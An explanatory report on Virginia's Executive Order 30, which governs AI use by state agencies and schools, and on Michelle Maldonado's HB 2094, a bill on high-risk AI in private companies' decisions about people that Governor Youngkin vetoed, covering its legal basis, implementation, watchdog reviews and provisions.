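# Virginia's Executive Order 30 on AI and Michelle Maldonado's bill to regulate private AI companies

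## Who are Youngkin and Maldonado, and what could each of them require?

Glenn Youngkin, then the Republican governor of Virginia, signed Executive Order 30 on January 18, 2024. The order set rules for the artificial intelligence (AI) that state agencies use and guidelines for AI in education. Michelle Maldonado, a Democratic member of the state legislature, wanted a law that imposed duties on private companies that build or use AI for important decisions about people. Her bill, the High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act (HB 2094), narrowly passed the legislature in February 2025. Youngkin vetoed it on March 24, 2025, saying his own order already provided responsible governance.

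The order and the bill applied to largely different people, mainly for constitutional reasons. A governor of Virginia can direct state agencies, but to put general duties on private companies he needs a statute from the General Assembly, the state's two-house legislature.

### The two officials

Youngkin was governor from January 2022 to January 2026. Under *Article V. Executive* of the Constitution of Virginia, a governor serves a four-year term and cannot serve consecutive terms. The same article gives the governor authority over state agencies. With some exceptions, he appoints the heads of the executive departments, whom he can remove at will, and he can demand written information from them under oath and inspect their books. For AI policy, Youngkin relied on the Office of Regulatory Management, which he had created by executive order in July 2022, as Virginia Business reported in *ORM,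 VITA to establish use standards, look for testing opportunities*. Its head was Andrew Wheeler, who had run the US Environmental Protection Agency under President Donald Trump.

Maldonado represents the 20th District, in the Manassas area of Northern Virginia, in the House of Delegates, the legislature's lower house. She is a former technology lawyer who once worked for AOL, according to Dogwood's *Trump tries to block AI regulations as Virginia lawmakers eye reforms* (2025). Her official biography, Virginia DHCD's *Delegate Michelle Maldonado*, lists her as the founder and chair of the legislature's Technology & Innovation Caucus, which has members from both parties and both houses. She also belongs to the Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), the legislature's advisory body on technology, and to the House committee that first heard her AI bills.

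None of these posts gives her the power to require anything. The legislature can make law only by passing a bill, under *Section 11. Enactment of laws* in the Constitution of Virginia. A committee of each house must consider the bill and report it. A majority of those voting in each house, including at least two-fifths of the members elected to that house, must then approve the bill before it goes to the governor.

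### What an executive order can reach

Virginia's constitution does not expressly give the governor the power to issue executive orders. The state's attorneys general have described the limits of this power in formal opinions, which courts may find persuasive but do not have to follow. Gerald Baliles wrote one of the most useful opinions in the early 1980s, and a blog post, *Stroke of the pen, law of the land. Kind of cool* (2006), quotes it at length. Baliles accepted executive orders where a statute expressly gives the governor the power, where there is a genuine emergency, and where the order is administrative rather than legislative. He added that a governor may not use one "when a law is required" or to set up an agency with power to enforce the law, though an advisory body is allowed.

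If a governor ordered every landlord in the state to test their software for bias or pay a fine, that would clearly be legislation, because it would put a new duty on private citizens and penalize those who didn't comply. Nobody had declared an emergency, and Virginia had no general AI statute authorizing such an order. Dogwood found only narrow ones, on criminal proceedings, health care facilities and police questioning of children.

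The limits apply inside state government too. In 2006 Attorney General Bob McDonnell concluded that Governor Tim Kaine had exceeded his powers by issuing an order that barred discrimination based on sexual orientation in state employment. McDonnell reasoned that the General Assembly decides which groups the law protects, and that since 1997 it had considered 17 bills to add sexual orientation to various statutes and passed none. He also noted that a governor's authority to set policy covers only the executive branch, not the legislature or the courts.

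The blogger who reported this opinion thought McDonnell also wrote part of it to keep the governor's order from being used in lawsuits against private employers. Kaine had declared his rule to be the policy of the whole commonwealth, and in Virginia a dismissed worker can sue a private employer for a firing that violates public policy. A lawyer might have cited the order in such a suit. This is only a guess about McDonnell's motives, but such a suit is one way an order addressed to state agencies might have ended up binding private firms.

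Attorney General Jason Miyares issued a more recent opinion, about Youngkin himself, in July 2023. Two Democratic legislators had asked whether Youngkin could add a chief diversity officer to his cabinet when a statute already provided for a similar official. Miyares answered that Youngkin could, because organizing his own cabinet is administration. In the opinion, much of which appears in Ezel's *Can the Governor of Virginia create a Chief Diversity, Opportunity & Inclusion*, Miyares also restated that the governor "is without power to enact, repeal or suspend legislation".

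Executive Order 30 stays within these bounds. In *EO 30*, from the Office of the Governor of Virginia, Youngkin cited Article V as his authority and directed "all Executive Branch Agencies" to follow standards that the Virginia Information Technologies Agency (VITA) would publish. The Code of Virginia's *§ 2.2-103. Authority to formulate executive branch policies* also makes the governor responsible for the policies of the executive branch. The technology standards extend to the state's suppliers, so a software company that sells AI to an agency has to meet them, as it would any customer's terms. They don't apply to a company that sells only to landlords or hospitals.

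### The terms of the bill

HB 2094 depended on five terms, which one rental application can illustrate. A woman in Richmond applies for an apartment. The company that manages the building uses a program to score each applicant, and those with low scores rarely get a lease.

The firm that built the program and sold it is the *developer*. Under the bill, a developer was anyone doing business in Virginia who builds a high-risk AI system and makes it available to others, or who deliberately and substantially changes one, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Comprehensive AI Bill Poised for Governor's Signature in Virginia* (2025). A reseller that bought the program and rebuilt its scoring would also count.

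The management company is the *deployer*, because it uses the program to make or inform a decision about her.

Whether she gets the apartment is a *consequential decision*, one with a major effect on a person's access to something like housing, credit or health care. Baker Botts' *Virginia Legislature Passes First AI Bill of 2025* (2025), another law firm's summary, lists education, employment, financial services and legal services among the areas covered.

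The scoring program is a *high-risk AI system* if it is meant to make that decision or to weigh heavily in it. The bill covered only high-risk systems, so it would not have applied if the same management company used AI to schedule its plumbers. Williams Mullen, in *Virginia's High-Risk AI Developer and Deployer Act Awaits Governor's Signature* (2025), judged the bill narrower than the similar law Colorado had already passed.

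*Algorithmic discrimination* would occur if using the program led to unlawful unequal treatment of a protected group, for example if it scored applicants lower because of their race or religion. The definition also covers unlawful unequal effects, so it could apply even if the management company did not intend to discriminate. Reich explains in *Virginia Passes Second Of Its Kind AI Anti-Discrimination Statute* that the bill's purpose was to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

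If a state agency used a similar program to sort applications for a public benefit, Youngkin could set rules for it by signing an executive order. To set rules for the apartment building's program, Maldonado needed a majority in both houses and a governor who would let her bill become law.

### From the 2023 directive to the change of governor

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Youngkin signs a directive asking for recommendations on AI in state government |
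| January 9, 2024 | Maldonado files HB 747, her first attempt at an AI law for companies |
| January 18, 2024 | Youngkin signs Executive Order 30 |
| February 5, 2024 | A House committee puts HB 747 off to 2025 |
| January 7, 2025 | Maldonado files HB 2094 |
| February 4, 2025 | The House passes HB 2094, 51 to 47 |
| February 19, 2025 | The Senate passes an amended version, 21 to 19 |
| February 20, 2025 | The House accepts the Senate's version, 52 to 46 |
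| March 24, 2025 | Youngkin vetoes HB 2094 |
| April 2, 2025 | The House sustains the veto |
| January 17, 2026 | Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat, succeeds Youngkin |

In Executive Directive Number Five, issued in September 2023, Youngkin asked for advice on AI. He told the Office of Regulatory Management to work with VITA's chief information officer on four matters, listed in *Youngkin signs executive directive on AI* (Barnabi, 2023): what Virginia law already required of AI, what policy standards agencies needed, what technical safeguards they needed, and how schools and colleges should prepare students while guarding against misuse. He also asked for possible pilot projects in state agencies and a study of what AI would mean for electricity generation. These requests concerned the government's own use of AI, education or the state's economy, not how Virginia should regulate private companies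 that use AI to make decisions about people.

Wheeler delivered the recommendations in mid-December, a day before they were due. The administration kept the drafts private at first because the governor had questions about them. Maldonado responded calmly in an interview for VPM News' *General Assembly, Youngkin's admin are already working on AI policy* (2023). She said she wanted "some transparency" but also wanted the work to be accurate, and she described the legislature and the administration as being on "parallel tracks".

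Maldonado filed the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 747* (2024), the Artificial Intelligence Developer Act, nine days before Youngkin signed his order, so the bill cannot have been a response to it. The bill would have required developers and deployers to avoid certain risks, protect against discrimination, make disclosures and carry out impact assessments, which are written reviews of a system's purpose, data, risks and safeguards. The attorney general would have enforced it.

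Maldonado at first regarded Executive Order 30 as a positive step and kept pressing for legislation with operating standards and protection against discrimination, according to *Youngkin Looks To Change State Policy On AI*, a short news summary from The Republican Standard in January 2024. The summary paraphrases her without quoting her, so it is weak evidence of how warmly she spoke of the order. But it fits what she had told VPM News a month earlier, and it suggests that she did not see the order as a substitute for her bill.

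HB 747 never reached a vote of the full House. According to Plural Policy's *HB 747* (2024), the Communications, Technology and Innovation Committee, on which Maldonado sat, carried it over to the next year by voice vote, and no further action followed. BillTrack50's *Virginia House Communications, Technology and Innovation Committee* page lists the bill as dead.

In the meantime, the AI subcommittee of JCOTS discussed the bill on September 3, 2024, with Maldonado present as one of three members. According to the commission's *Meeting Summary* (2024), the members went over the penalties, which ran from $1,000 to $10,000 for willful violations. Maldonado stressed that the act would apply to every industry, not just the public sector, and said she planned to adjust its definitions. Another member, Senator Lashrecse Aird, had her own bill on public bodies' use of AI, and the chair, Senator Adam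 Ebbin, asked staff to try drafting language that merged the two.

In January 2025 Maldonado introduced another bill, HB 2094. It had 23 sponsors, whereas she had been the only one listed on HB 747, but it still passed only narrowly. Two House committees approved it by 12 votes to 10, according to Plural Policy's *HB 2094* (2025), which draws on the legislature's own data, and the votes in the full chambers were nearly as close. Some accounts date its final passage to February 19, when the Senate approved an amended version, and others to February 20, when the House gave its required agreement to the changes.

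Under the Constitution of Virginia, Youngkin could then sign the bill, veto it, or send it back with specific amendments, which each house could accept by a simple majority. If he did nothing, it would become law without his signature. A governor normally has seven days to decide, but has thirty days from adjournment for bills that arrive at the end of a session or after it. Youngkin's deadline was 11:59 p.m. on March 24. He vetoed the bill that day, calling its framework "burdensome", as Steptoe reported in *Virginia High-Risk AI Bill Vetoed*.

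The legislature can override a veto if two-thirds of the members present in each house vote for the bill and those two-thirds include a majority of all the members elected to that house. The house where the bill began votes first, and if it fails to override, the veto stands. Legislators take up vetoed bills at a reconvened session. FindLaw's *Virginia Constitution of 1971* limits that session to three days unless legislators extend it, and allows no other business.

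HB 2094 was never close to that threshold. It won 52 votes in the House on February 20, and an override would have taken 66 if the 98 delegates who voted that day had all been present again. It won 21 votes in the Senate, where an override would have taken 27 with all 40 members present. The House sustained the veto on April 2, and the bill did not go back to the Senate.

The companies' duties under the bill would have begun on July 1, 2026, nearly six months after Youngkin left office. In December 2025, with his successor, Spanberger, elected but not yet in office, Maldonado told Dogwood that she had no plans to reintroduce the bill and now favored a more targeted approach.

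When Spanberger became governor, she gained the power to keep, rewrite or cancel Executive Order 30 without asking the legislature. PolicyRisk's list of Virginia announcements shows that one of her earliest orders, Executive Order 10, rescinded an earlier Executive Order 47. Had HB 2094 become law, she could not have repealed it on her own, because only the General Assembly can pass a bill to repeal a statute.

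## What does Executive Order 30 require of state agencies and schools, and how well has it worked?

Executive Order 30 contains few detailed rules. Most are in documents that Youngkin told state agencies to follow, and the main documents already existed when he signed the order. VITA finished its technology standard in November 2023, and the policy standards are dated January 17, 2024, the day before the signing.

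Woods Rogers' *Overview of Virginia's AI Executive Order*, a law firm's summary, lists five main directives, some binding and others advisory.

| Part of the order | Who had to carry it out | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Policy standards | Office of Regulatory Management and VITA | Binding on executive branch agencies |
| Information technology standards | VITA | Binding on executive branch agencies and their AI suppliers |
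| Education guidelines | State education agencies | Tasks for those agencies, mostly advice for local school boards, colleges and teachers |
| Law enforcement standards, due October 2024 | Secretary of Public Safety and Homeland Security, with the attorney general's office | Standards for state law enforcement, models for local police |
| Task force of experts | Office of Regulatory Management | Advice only |

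Youngkin also proposed $600,000 in his budget for AI pilots in state agencies. The pilots were meant to evaluate how well the new standards worked, according to the press release *Governor Glenn Youngkin Signs Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The task force's final report two years later mentions pilots and proofs of concept but does not account for the $600,000 or give results from such an evaluation.

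### How a state agency gets an AI tool approved

VITA's *Policy Standards for the Utilization of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) requires state agencies to show that AI is the best way to get the result they want. For example, before buying a program that sorts applications for food assistance and marks some for refusal, an agency must compare other technologies and processes and analyze the costs and benefits.

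The program counts as an external system because it analyzes data about individual citizens. An internal system only helps an agency run its own office. The policy standards require the same approval process for both, and VITA's *Registering AI tech* (2024) sets out that process step by step.

The agency's information security officer first fills in a form for the AI registry, the state's central record of AI systems that agencies use or want to use. The form covers the AI system's purpose, model type, inputs, outputs and underlying data sets. The agency's IT representative then enters some of the same information in a second computer system, attaches a PDF of the first form and approves the request. The agency head also approves it.

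VITA reviews the request next, and the state's chief information officer, who heads VITA, makes a recommendation. VITA emails the request to the cabinet secretary who oversees the agency, and the secretary approves or rejects it. The policy standards also call for the Secretary of Administration to review the ethical issues in consultation with the governor's chief counsel. The eight steps in VITA's instructions don't include that review, so it is unclear when it was meant to happen.

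The technology standard, VITA's *Enterprise Solutions Architecture Artificial Intelligence* (2023), adds rules for the program itself. The agency and its supplier must be able to switch it off if it behaves unexpectedly, and they must log how it reaches decisions. They may use facial recognition to confirm a person's identity but not to track anyone. An agency needs an approved exception to depart from any of these rules.

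Under the technology standard, this process does not apply to security systems, research and teaching at public colleges, or AI "embedded within common commercial products". The last exemption appears to conflict with the order, which, as published by the Virginia Governor's Office, extends the standards to AI embedded in commercial systems. The exemption could also cover a lot of everyday use, since office software now often includes an AI assistant.

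### Discrimination, explanations and disclaimers

Before approving the food assistance program, the responsible manager must verify that it will not cause unlawful discrimination or an unlawful disparate impact. A disparate impact occurs when a rule that looks neutral disadvantages one group more than others. If the program gave lower scores to applicants who had changed address often, and veterans moved more than other applicants, it could reject veterans more often without using any data on military service. The protected characteristics in the policy standards include veteran status, race, sex, religion, disability, gender identity and lawful source of income.

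The standards don't specify a statistical test or threshold for this check, and the first people to carry it out are employees of the agency that wants the program. They must also review any bias testing the vendor has done. The technology standard also requires agencies to certify their systems every year against criteria from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, and one criterion is the management of harmful bias. To support the registry submission, the state's Office of Data Governance and Analytics (ODGA) offers a questionnaire called the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*. The agency's lawyers take part in it for external and high-risk systems.

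The policy standards ban unexplainable or "blackbox" AI from any decision-making or approval process. Taken literally, this would exclude much of modern AI, since the builders of large neural networks usually cannot trace exactly why a model produced a given answer. The standards do not specify how much explanation is enough, so an agency could read the ban as excluding any large language model from benefit decisions, or accept a short list of the factors that influenced a score.

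The agency must give a disclaimer to any applicant the program refuses. If AI made the decision, the suggested wording is "This decision or output was generated by artificial intelligence." If AI only contributed to it, the wording is "created with assistance from artificial intelligence". For decisions about citizens, the agency must also disclose how it used AI, how far humans checked the result, and how to appeal, "if appealing is an option". This requirement does not create a new right to appeal.

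These rules conflict with a prominent official description of the order. The Virginia AI Task Force, a group of experts whom Youngkin appointed, delivered its final report on January 14, 2026, three days before he left office. The report, *Commonwealth of Virginia AI Strategy* (2026), says the order ensures that a human reviews any AI output and "makes the final decision".

The 2024 policy standards do not guarantee this. They require an agency to state in the registry whether a tool will make recommendations or decide on the user's behalf. One of the two disclaimers covers decisions that AI generates, and the other covers cases where AI does not make the final decision. Approvers must assess how much human oversight a tool has, but the standards set no minimum.

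Two other rules come closer to the task force's description. Humans must validate AI outcomes for bias and unintended consequences, and the technology standard requires a "human in the loop" where AI is part of an essential or business-critical process. But an agency could arguably satisfy the validation rule by checking a sample of refusals each month. There is no evidence that any Virginia agency lets AI decide cases alone. The administration encouraged agencies to leave final decisions to humans, but its written rules only partly required this.

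### The 2026 policy and the status of the order

VITA issued a revised *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Utilization Policy* (2026) on June 30, 2026, five months after Spanberger succeeded Youngkin. The policy keeps the discrimination check, the ban on black-box AI and the original disclaimers. The Secretary of Administration now gives final approval to every system, instead of the secretary who oversees the agency. The policy no longer mentions a separate ethics review with the governor's counsel.

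Agencies must now disclose their use of AI earlier. The food assistance agency would have to notify applicants before using AI to make a decision about them, whereas the 2024 disclaimer appeared on the decision itself. Agencies must also tell people when they are dealing with an AI system instead of a human, and tell job applicants when AI is used in hiring.

The policy gives extra protection to children, people receiving public benefits, and people whose health or criminal justice records an AI system processes. Systems that handle such data need more human oversight and regular audits for bias and disparate impact. Contracts with AI vendors must forbid them to train commercial products on citizens' personal information and require them to delete data within 90 days of the contract's end unless the law requires them to keep it.

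Agencies must also audit "high-risk" AI systems every year and send the results to VITA and the Secretary of Administration. The audits cover data handling, such as consent records and whether the system uses more personal information than it needs. The policy does not define "high-risk", so agencies must decide for themselves which systems to audit.

Executive Order 30 is probably still in force. The May 2026 workplan of the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), the legislature's watchdog over state agencies, describes the order as the origin of VITA's AI standards and registry and mentions no repeal. Spanberger has since created her own task force with *Executive Order 22* (2026), which *Virginia's New AI Task Force Should Address How Much Authority Autonomous AI* (Tsipursky, 2026) dates to September 18. In explaining why, she wrote about the risks from AI companies and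 did not mention Youngkin's order.

Cancelling the order would not necessarily end VITA's rules. The 2026 policy cites sections of the Code of Virginia as its authority, mainly those on the chief information officer's powers, and does not cite the order. The 2023 technology standard did the same.

### Schools and colleges

The education guidelines consist of six principles, some strategies and a list of who should do what. In the principles, the Commonwealth of Virginia told educators to:

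- do no harm, which includes protecting students' private information and avoiding biased algorithms;
- prioritize integrity, by teaching about ethics and cheating as well as about the technology;
- use AI to augment people and never to replace teachers or human judgment;
- harness AI to help students succeed, for example by adapting lessons to each of them;
- work in partnership with employers and with AI researchers at Virginia's colleges;
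- keep revisiting the guidelines as AI changes.

Executive Order 30 places its firmest duties on the Virginia Department of Education and the State Council of Higher Education for Virginia, which coordinates the state's colleges. Both agencies were to meet monthly with the education secretary's staff, write model policies, create training materials and set up processes for approving AI tools. They were also to work with the community college system to design short training credentials for educators.

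The guidelines leave the rest to 131 local school divisions, the governing boards of public colleges, and teachers. They say boards should adopt an acceptable use policy and clarify when students may use AI in assignments. Teachers should explain those rules to students and parents, and design work that calls for original thought. The guidelines contain no penalty for a board that does nothing, and the task force later said the state was encouraging local divisions to write their own policies.

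According to the task force, the state's association of school superintendents, working with the Department of Education and a training company, ran a program that helped 75 school systems plan for generative AI. That would be a little over half of the state's divisions. Each regional group received four in-person training sessions. The department also issued model policies on acceptable use, data privacy and internet safety. The higher education council supported a summit at George Mason University and released a reference guide by two of the university's professors.

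The administration's own appointees compiled this list of activities. It shows that the state agencies did much of what the guidelines assigned them. The task force did not report how many school divisions had adopted an AI policy, or whether students learned more or cheated less.

Both houses of the Virginia General Assembly have since passed *H 1186* (2026), which would put some of this work into statute. The bill requires the Department of Education to develop guidance on the safe use of AI in teaching and establishes a pilot program.

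### Late standards for the police

Youngkin gave his public safety secretary, Terry Cole, and the attorney general's office until October 2024 to produce the law enforcement standards. The standards were seven months late in June 2025, according to VPM News (2025). The State Police went at least that long without AI standards for police work, although VITA's general rules covered them as an executive branch agency.

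The task force reported that the state had issued model guidelines for law enforcement by January 2026. It said the guidelines drew on AI that state and local police were already using or piloting.

### What the legislature's watchdog found

The best evidence on how the order has worked comes from two JLARC reviews. The earlier one, *Overview on the Virginia Information Technologies Agency (VITA) and AI*, was a staff briefing to legislators on November 10, 2025. The staff looked at the registry, interviewed a few agencies and used a national survey of chief information officers to compare Virginia with other states.

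The registry held more than 180 uses of AI at the end of October 2025, and VITA had approved just over 90 of them. Most of the approved examples that the staff gave were modest. The Virginia Racing Commission was using AI to transcribe its hearings, and VITA was developing a chatbot to help people navigate its website. The Department of Corrections was using AI to improve how it monitors and secures its facilities, which could affect people more seriously.

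The staff called the registry "out of date and incomplete". Agencies did not update their entries regularly, and some were unsure which uses to enter. Others had not reported uses at all, so nobody had checked those uses against the standards. The staff cautioned that they had done too few interviews to tell how widespread the omissions were.

Some agencies also complained that the registry ran on several poorly coordinated systems, which is consistent with VITA's instructions for entering the same tool twice. Agencies wanted clearer guidance and more chances to learn from one another. VITA was already working on a simpler registry and a team to give more consistent advice. The staff made no formal recommendations.

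Virginia's formal AI oversight compared reasonably well with that of other states. It had policies on responsible use and security, as did 67% of states in the national survey, and a registry of AI uses, as did 61%. But the briefing did not examine whether the approved tools were accurate or treated people fairly.

Two months later the task force reported more than 120 uses "being studied or applied", without explaining how it reached that figure, which falls between JLARC's count of approved uses and its count of all entries. Since some agencies had left uses out of the registry, none of these figures is a reliable total. They also do not show how many of the tools help make decisions about people.

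JLARC's larger study came out on October 13, 2026. In its workplan, JLARC (2026) had listed four questions: how agencies use AI, whether the state is well placed to use it responsibly, how legislators can address the greatest risks to the public, and what will affect AI's cost and availability. Staff planned to interview experts and study what other states had done, according to WTVR's *Virginia lawmakers study AI risks and potential new regulations* (2026).

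*JLARC* (Scott, 2026) reported a harsher verdict this time, that state government was "falling short" in preparing to benefit from AI and to guard against its misuse. *Virginia IT agency is ‘falling short’ in AI oversight, state watchdog warns* (Mirshahi, 2026) reported that JLARC also criticized VITA's oversight, finding unclear rules and no guidance on assessing risk. These findings came more than three months after VITA revised its policy.

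JLARC's finding about risk is consistent with the 2026 policy, which requires audits of high-risk systems without defining high-risk systems. The finding fits less well with ODGA's questionnaire, which gives agencies a form for assessing a system. The questionnaire is undated and may be newer than JLARC's research, or JLARC may not have considered a form to be guidance.

JLARC's reviewers concluded that the state needs risk-based criteria and timely updates (Palmer, 2026, *JLARC report*). Under such criteria, the scrutiny a tool receives would depend on the harm it could do. The 2024 policy standards required the same chain of approvals for a program that transcribes horse racing hearings as for one that refuses food assistance. This may help explain why about half the registry's entries lacked approval in 2025, although JLARC's staff did not make that connection in their briefing. JLARC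 also called for more expertise, both to regulate the state's own AI and to write AI laws (Dickens, 2026, *Report calls for more expertise to regulate AI’s use within state government*).

One opportunity JLARC identified was using AI to reduce errors in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, the federal food aid program that Virginia administers. Such a tool would process data about people receiving public benefits, so the 2026 policy would require extra human oversight and regular bias audits. An agency would most need the missing guidance on risk in a case like this.

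### The bills to put rules for public bodies into law

In 2025 legislators tried to put rules for the government's own AI into law. Delegate Anthony's *House Bill No. 2046* (Virginia General Assembly, 2025) and Senator Aird's *Senate Bill No. 1214* (Virginia General Assembly, 2025) had the same title and covered the development, deployment and use of high-risk AI by public bodies. Both would have amended the section of the Code on the chief information officer's powers, added a chapter on high-risk AI, and provided for a work group and a report. Despite the earlier idea of merging Aird's proposal with Maldonado's, the rules for government and for companies were in separate bills.

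Aird's bill went through two Senate committees in January 2025, and each proposed a substitute text. Anthony's bill passed the House and was before a Senate committee on February 12. Neither bill appears to have become law. None of the Code sections that VITA's June 2026 policy lists as its basis comes from the chapter the bills would have created. This evidence is indirect and does not show where each bill failed. With no such statute, VITA can rewrite many of the rules for state agencies without a legislative vote, as it did in June 2026.

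## What would Maldonado's bill have required of private companies?

HB 2094 would have required companies to look for discrimination risks in AI systems they sold or used for important decisions, to document what they found, and to explain some decisions to the people affected. It would not have banned any type of AI. Its requirements would have applied only to systems that met a narrow test, and companies would usually have been the first to judge whether their systems met it.

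### The test for a high-risk system

The final text, the Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), defined a high-risk AI system as one "specifically intended" to make a consequential decision autonomously, or to be a "substantial factor" in making one. An AI output was a substantial factor only if it could change the outcome and was the "principal basis" for the decision. "Principal basis" meant using the output to make a decision without human review, oversight, involvement or intervention, or without "meaningful consideration by a human".

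The bill would have covered the program used by the Richmond apartment building's management company if the program rejected low-scoring applicants automatically, but probably not if a leasing agent read every application and treated the score as one factor among several.

An agent who accepts every recommendation without opening the file is a harder case. Because the definition joins its two conditions with "or", a court could have decided that any human involvement put the program outside the bill. It could also have decided that the agent's approval did not count because the agent never meaningfully considered the application.

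The bill also excluded systems intended to perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a human had already finished, detect patterns in past decisions, or prepare for an assessment. A vendor might have argued that scoring tenants was only preparatory. The bill separately excluded 19 technologies, including calculators, spreadsheets and anti-fraud tools that don't use facial recognition. It also excluded chatbots that give information or recommendations, if their terms of use prohibit discriminatory or unlawful content.

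### The decisions covered and the main exemptions

The bill treated a decision as consequential only if it had a material legal or similarly significant effect on a person in one of nine areas. The bill did not apply to governments, and several of the nine areas had large exemptions.

| Area of decision | Who or what the bill largely left out |
|---|---|
| Parole, probation, pardons and other release | Government bodies, which make most of these decisions |
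| Education enrollment or opportunity | Public schools |
| Access to employment | Probably people who already have the job |
| Financial or lending services | Banks, credit unions and mortgage lenders whose regulators have guidance or rules on high-risk AI |
| Health care services | Telehealth providers; other providers covered by federal health privacy law, for administrative uses and for advice that a clinician must act on |
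| Housing | No exemption specific to housing |
| Insurance | Insurers that state or federal regulators already examine for unfair discrimination |
| Marital status | Government bodies |
| Legal services | No exemption specific to legal services |

The lenders' exemption appears to contain a drafting error. The matching clause for insurers requires any AI guidance they rely on to help prevent algorithmic discrimination. The lenders' clause breaks off after "such guidance or regulations", where that condition would be expected.

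Other exemptions applied across all nine areas. The bill did not cover systems that a federal agency had approved or that met federal standards at least as strict as its own. It also did not restrict steps a company took at a consumer's request before entering into a contract. The apartment manager could have argued that screening an applicant was such a step. But the company would have had to prove that it qualified, and the bill required courts to read exemptions narrowly.

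### Job applicants, employees and business owners

The bill protected "consumers", meaning Virginia residents acting only in an individual or household context. The definition excluded anyone acting "in a commercial or employment context", even though access to employment was one of the nine areas. Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, reconciled the two provisions by distinguishing applicants from employees. A job applicant is acting for personal reasons and so arguably remains a consumer. An employee whose employer uses AI to score their productivity is probably acting in an employment context.

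On this reading, the bill would have imposed duties on a company that used AI to choose whom to hire, but probably not on one that used AI to choose whom to promote or dismiss. A court could have excluded job applicants too, but that would have left the employment category with almost no effect, and courts usually avoid interpretations that make part of a law pointless.

The exclusion also affected business owners. A woman applying for a loan would have been a consumer if she were buying a home, but not if she were opening a bakery, because that is a commercial context. The lender would have had no obligations to her under the bill in the second case. Virginia's existing privacy law, the Consumer Data Protection Act, has the same exclusion.

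### What developers had to do

The firm that built the tenant-screening program would have had to take reasonable care to protect consumers from discrimination. The duty would have covered only known or reasonably foreseeable risks from uses that the firm intended and had agreed to in its contracts.

The firm could not have provided the program to the management company without documents describing:

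- its purpose, intended uses and outputs;
- its known limits and any foreseeable risks of discrimination;
- how the firm had evaluated it and what the firm had done to reduce those risks;
- how people should use and monitor it, and how they should not use it.

These documents had to contain enough information for the management company to complete an impact assessment. The developer had 90 days to update them after a substantial change to the program. It could withhold trade secrets and information that would create a security risk, but had to say that it was withholding something and why.

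The bill did not expressly require developers to test for discrimination. In *House Bill 2094* (2025), a letter to a Senate committee, Consumer Reports asked for mandatory tests for disparate impact and a ban on selling products whose tests revealed an unjustified disparate impact. The documentation rule would still have put some pressure on developers to test, since a firm that had run no tests would have had little to write about its evaluation.

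Developers of high-risk generative AI would also have had to make synthetic images, audio and video identifiable. Ogletree Deakins read this rule as aimed at deepfakes. It would have covered few deepfakes, because it applied only to high-risk systems, and most deepfake tools aren't used to decide who gets a loan or an apartment.

### What deployers had to do

The management company would have had the same general duty of reasonable care. Before using the program to decide on applications, it would also have needed a risk management policy and program that set out how its staff would identify, reduce and document discrimination risks. It would have had to complete an impact assessment too, and another before relying on a significant update. Each assessment would have had to cover the program's purpose, data and outputs, the foreseeable risks of discrimination, and the evidence that the program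 was valid and reliable. The company would have had to keep these records for at least three years after it stopped using the program.

The company would also have had to give notice no later than when it used the system "to interact with a consumer". The notice would have had to explain in plain language which personal characteristics the system measured, how it measured them and why they mattered to the decision. Consumer Reports pointed out that rental applicants usually deal with the landlord and never interact with the AI. It asked for the bill to require notice whenever a company used AI for the decision, but the final text kept the reference to interaction. A landlord could therefore have argued that applicants who were scored by AI but never interacted with it were not owed notice.

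If the company turned the applicant down, she would have had further rights only if the decision drew on personal data beyond what she had provided directly. For example, if the program had found an eviction record in a commercial database, the company would have had to tell her the main reasons for the refusal, the AI's part in it, and the type and source of the data. It would also have had to let her correct errors and appeal. If the program had used only the income and job history on her application form, she would have had none of these rights.

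An appeal had to allow for human review where this was "technically reasonable and practicable". Because the bill covered only decisions with little or no human involvement, the appeal would often have been the first time a person looked closely at the case. But the company did not have to offer an appeal if it was not in the consumer's best interest, for example if a delay might endanger their life. Consumer Reports objected that consumers can judge their own interests and can choose not to appeal.

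### Compliance through a recognized framework

Under the bill, an AI system was presumed to meet the "related requirements" if it conformed to the latest version of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001, or another nationally or internationally recognized framework. The NIST framework is voluntary guidance on identifying, measuring and managing AI risks. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organization manages its AI.

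A developer or deployer that met the bill's requirements would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care. If the attorney general had sued the management company over a biased program, the company could have shown that it followed the NIST framework. The attorney general would then have needed evidence that the company had been careless anyway.

The presumption probably gave companies only partial protection. The word "related" suggests that it covered only duties the framework addressed. A company that followed NIST's guidance but refused to hear appeals could still have violated the bill.

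### Enforcement by the attorney general

Only the attorney general could have enforced the bill. An ordinary violation would have carried a penalty of up to $1,000, and a willful one between $1,000 and $10,000, plus attorney fees and costs in both cases. Each violation would have counted separately, so a landlord that willfully refused to give 200 rejected applicants the required explanations could have faced penalties of $200,000 to $2 million if the court counted one violation per applicant.

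Under the bill, a company that discovered its own violation would have had a defense in court if it fixed the problem within 45 days, notified the attorney general, showed that it had mitigated any harm and was otherwise in compliance. If the attorney general found a violation that could be fixed, he could have given the company 45 days to fix it before suing. In deciding whether to do so, he would have had to weigh factors such as the company's size, the number of violations and the likelihood of injury to the public.

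People harmed by a violation could not have sued under the bill, but it expressly preserved their rights under other laws. The rejected applicant could still have brought a housing discrimination case. The bill's duties would have begun on July 1, 2026.

### Where the design came from

JCOTS studied Maldonado's earlier bill, HB 747, for much of 2024. *Artificial Intelligence*, the commission's November report (Palissery, 2024), suggested that legislators consider regulating both private companies and public bodies according to risk, with the NIST framework as a guide. This one-paragraph recommendation supported Maldonado's general approach without settling the details. The report also included an official estimate that enforcing HB 747 would require two attorneys, an investigator and a paralegal, at about $560,000 a year.

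In October, Maldonado told the Joint Commission on Technology and Science that her revised bill would clarify the duty of care, create the presumption in companies' favor and give them a chance to fix violations, according to the commission's *Annual Report of Activities* (2024). She also promised outside audits and said she would avoid undue burdens on small businesses. The commission endorsed the bill only "in concept" on December 3 because she was still changing it in response to comments.

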